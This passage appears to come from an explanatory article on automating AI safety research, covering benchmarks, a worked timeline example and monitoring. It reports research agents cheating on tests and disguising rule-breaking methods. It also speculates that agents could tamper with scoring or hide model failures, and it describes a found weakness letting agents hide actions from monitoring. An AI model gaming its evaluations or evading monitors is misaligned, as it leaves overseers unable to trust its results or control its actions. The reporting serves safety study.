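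Agents also need people to tell them what to measure. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the ten kinds of behaviour and checked the tests in advance. New or very rare dangers have no such tests, so the agents would have nothing to improve. A funder who pays for a good test of a neglected danger may therefore get a lot of cheap research afterwards. The test could also bring forward an automated solution to that danger by more than human work on a better-known problem would bring forward its solution.

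Automating research won't necessarily help safety more than it helps AI capabilities. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could fall behind because feedback on capabilities is easier to get, whereas some safety failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away and the safeguard against it is 36 months away, a gap of 12 months. If automation makes both kinds of research three times as fast, the gap shrinks to four months. If it makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in month 8 and the safeguard in month 24, so the gap grows to 16 months. With capability research three times as fast, safety research has to become at least 1.8 times as fast to keep the gap from growing.

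Some safety research has to come before automation because people need it to trust the automated results. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was harmless, such as resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise methods that broke the rules. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or hide the failures of a model it had trained.

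Companies need ways to monitor their agents for commercial reasons, so some of this work will happen without outside money, but it may not happen soon enough. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research hadn't checked the fixes.
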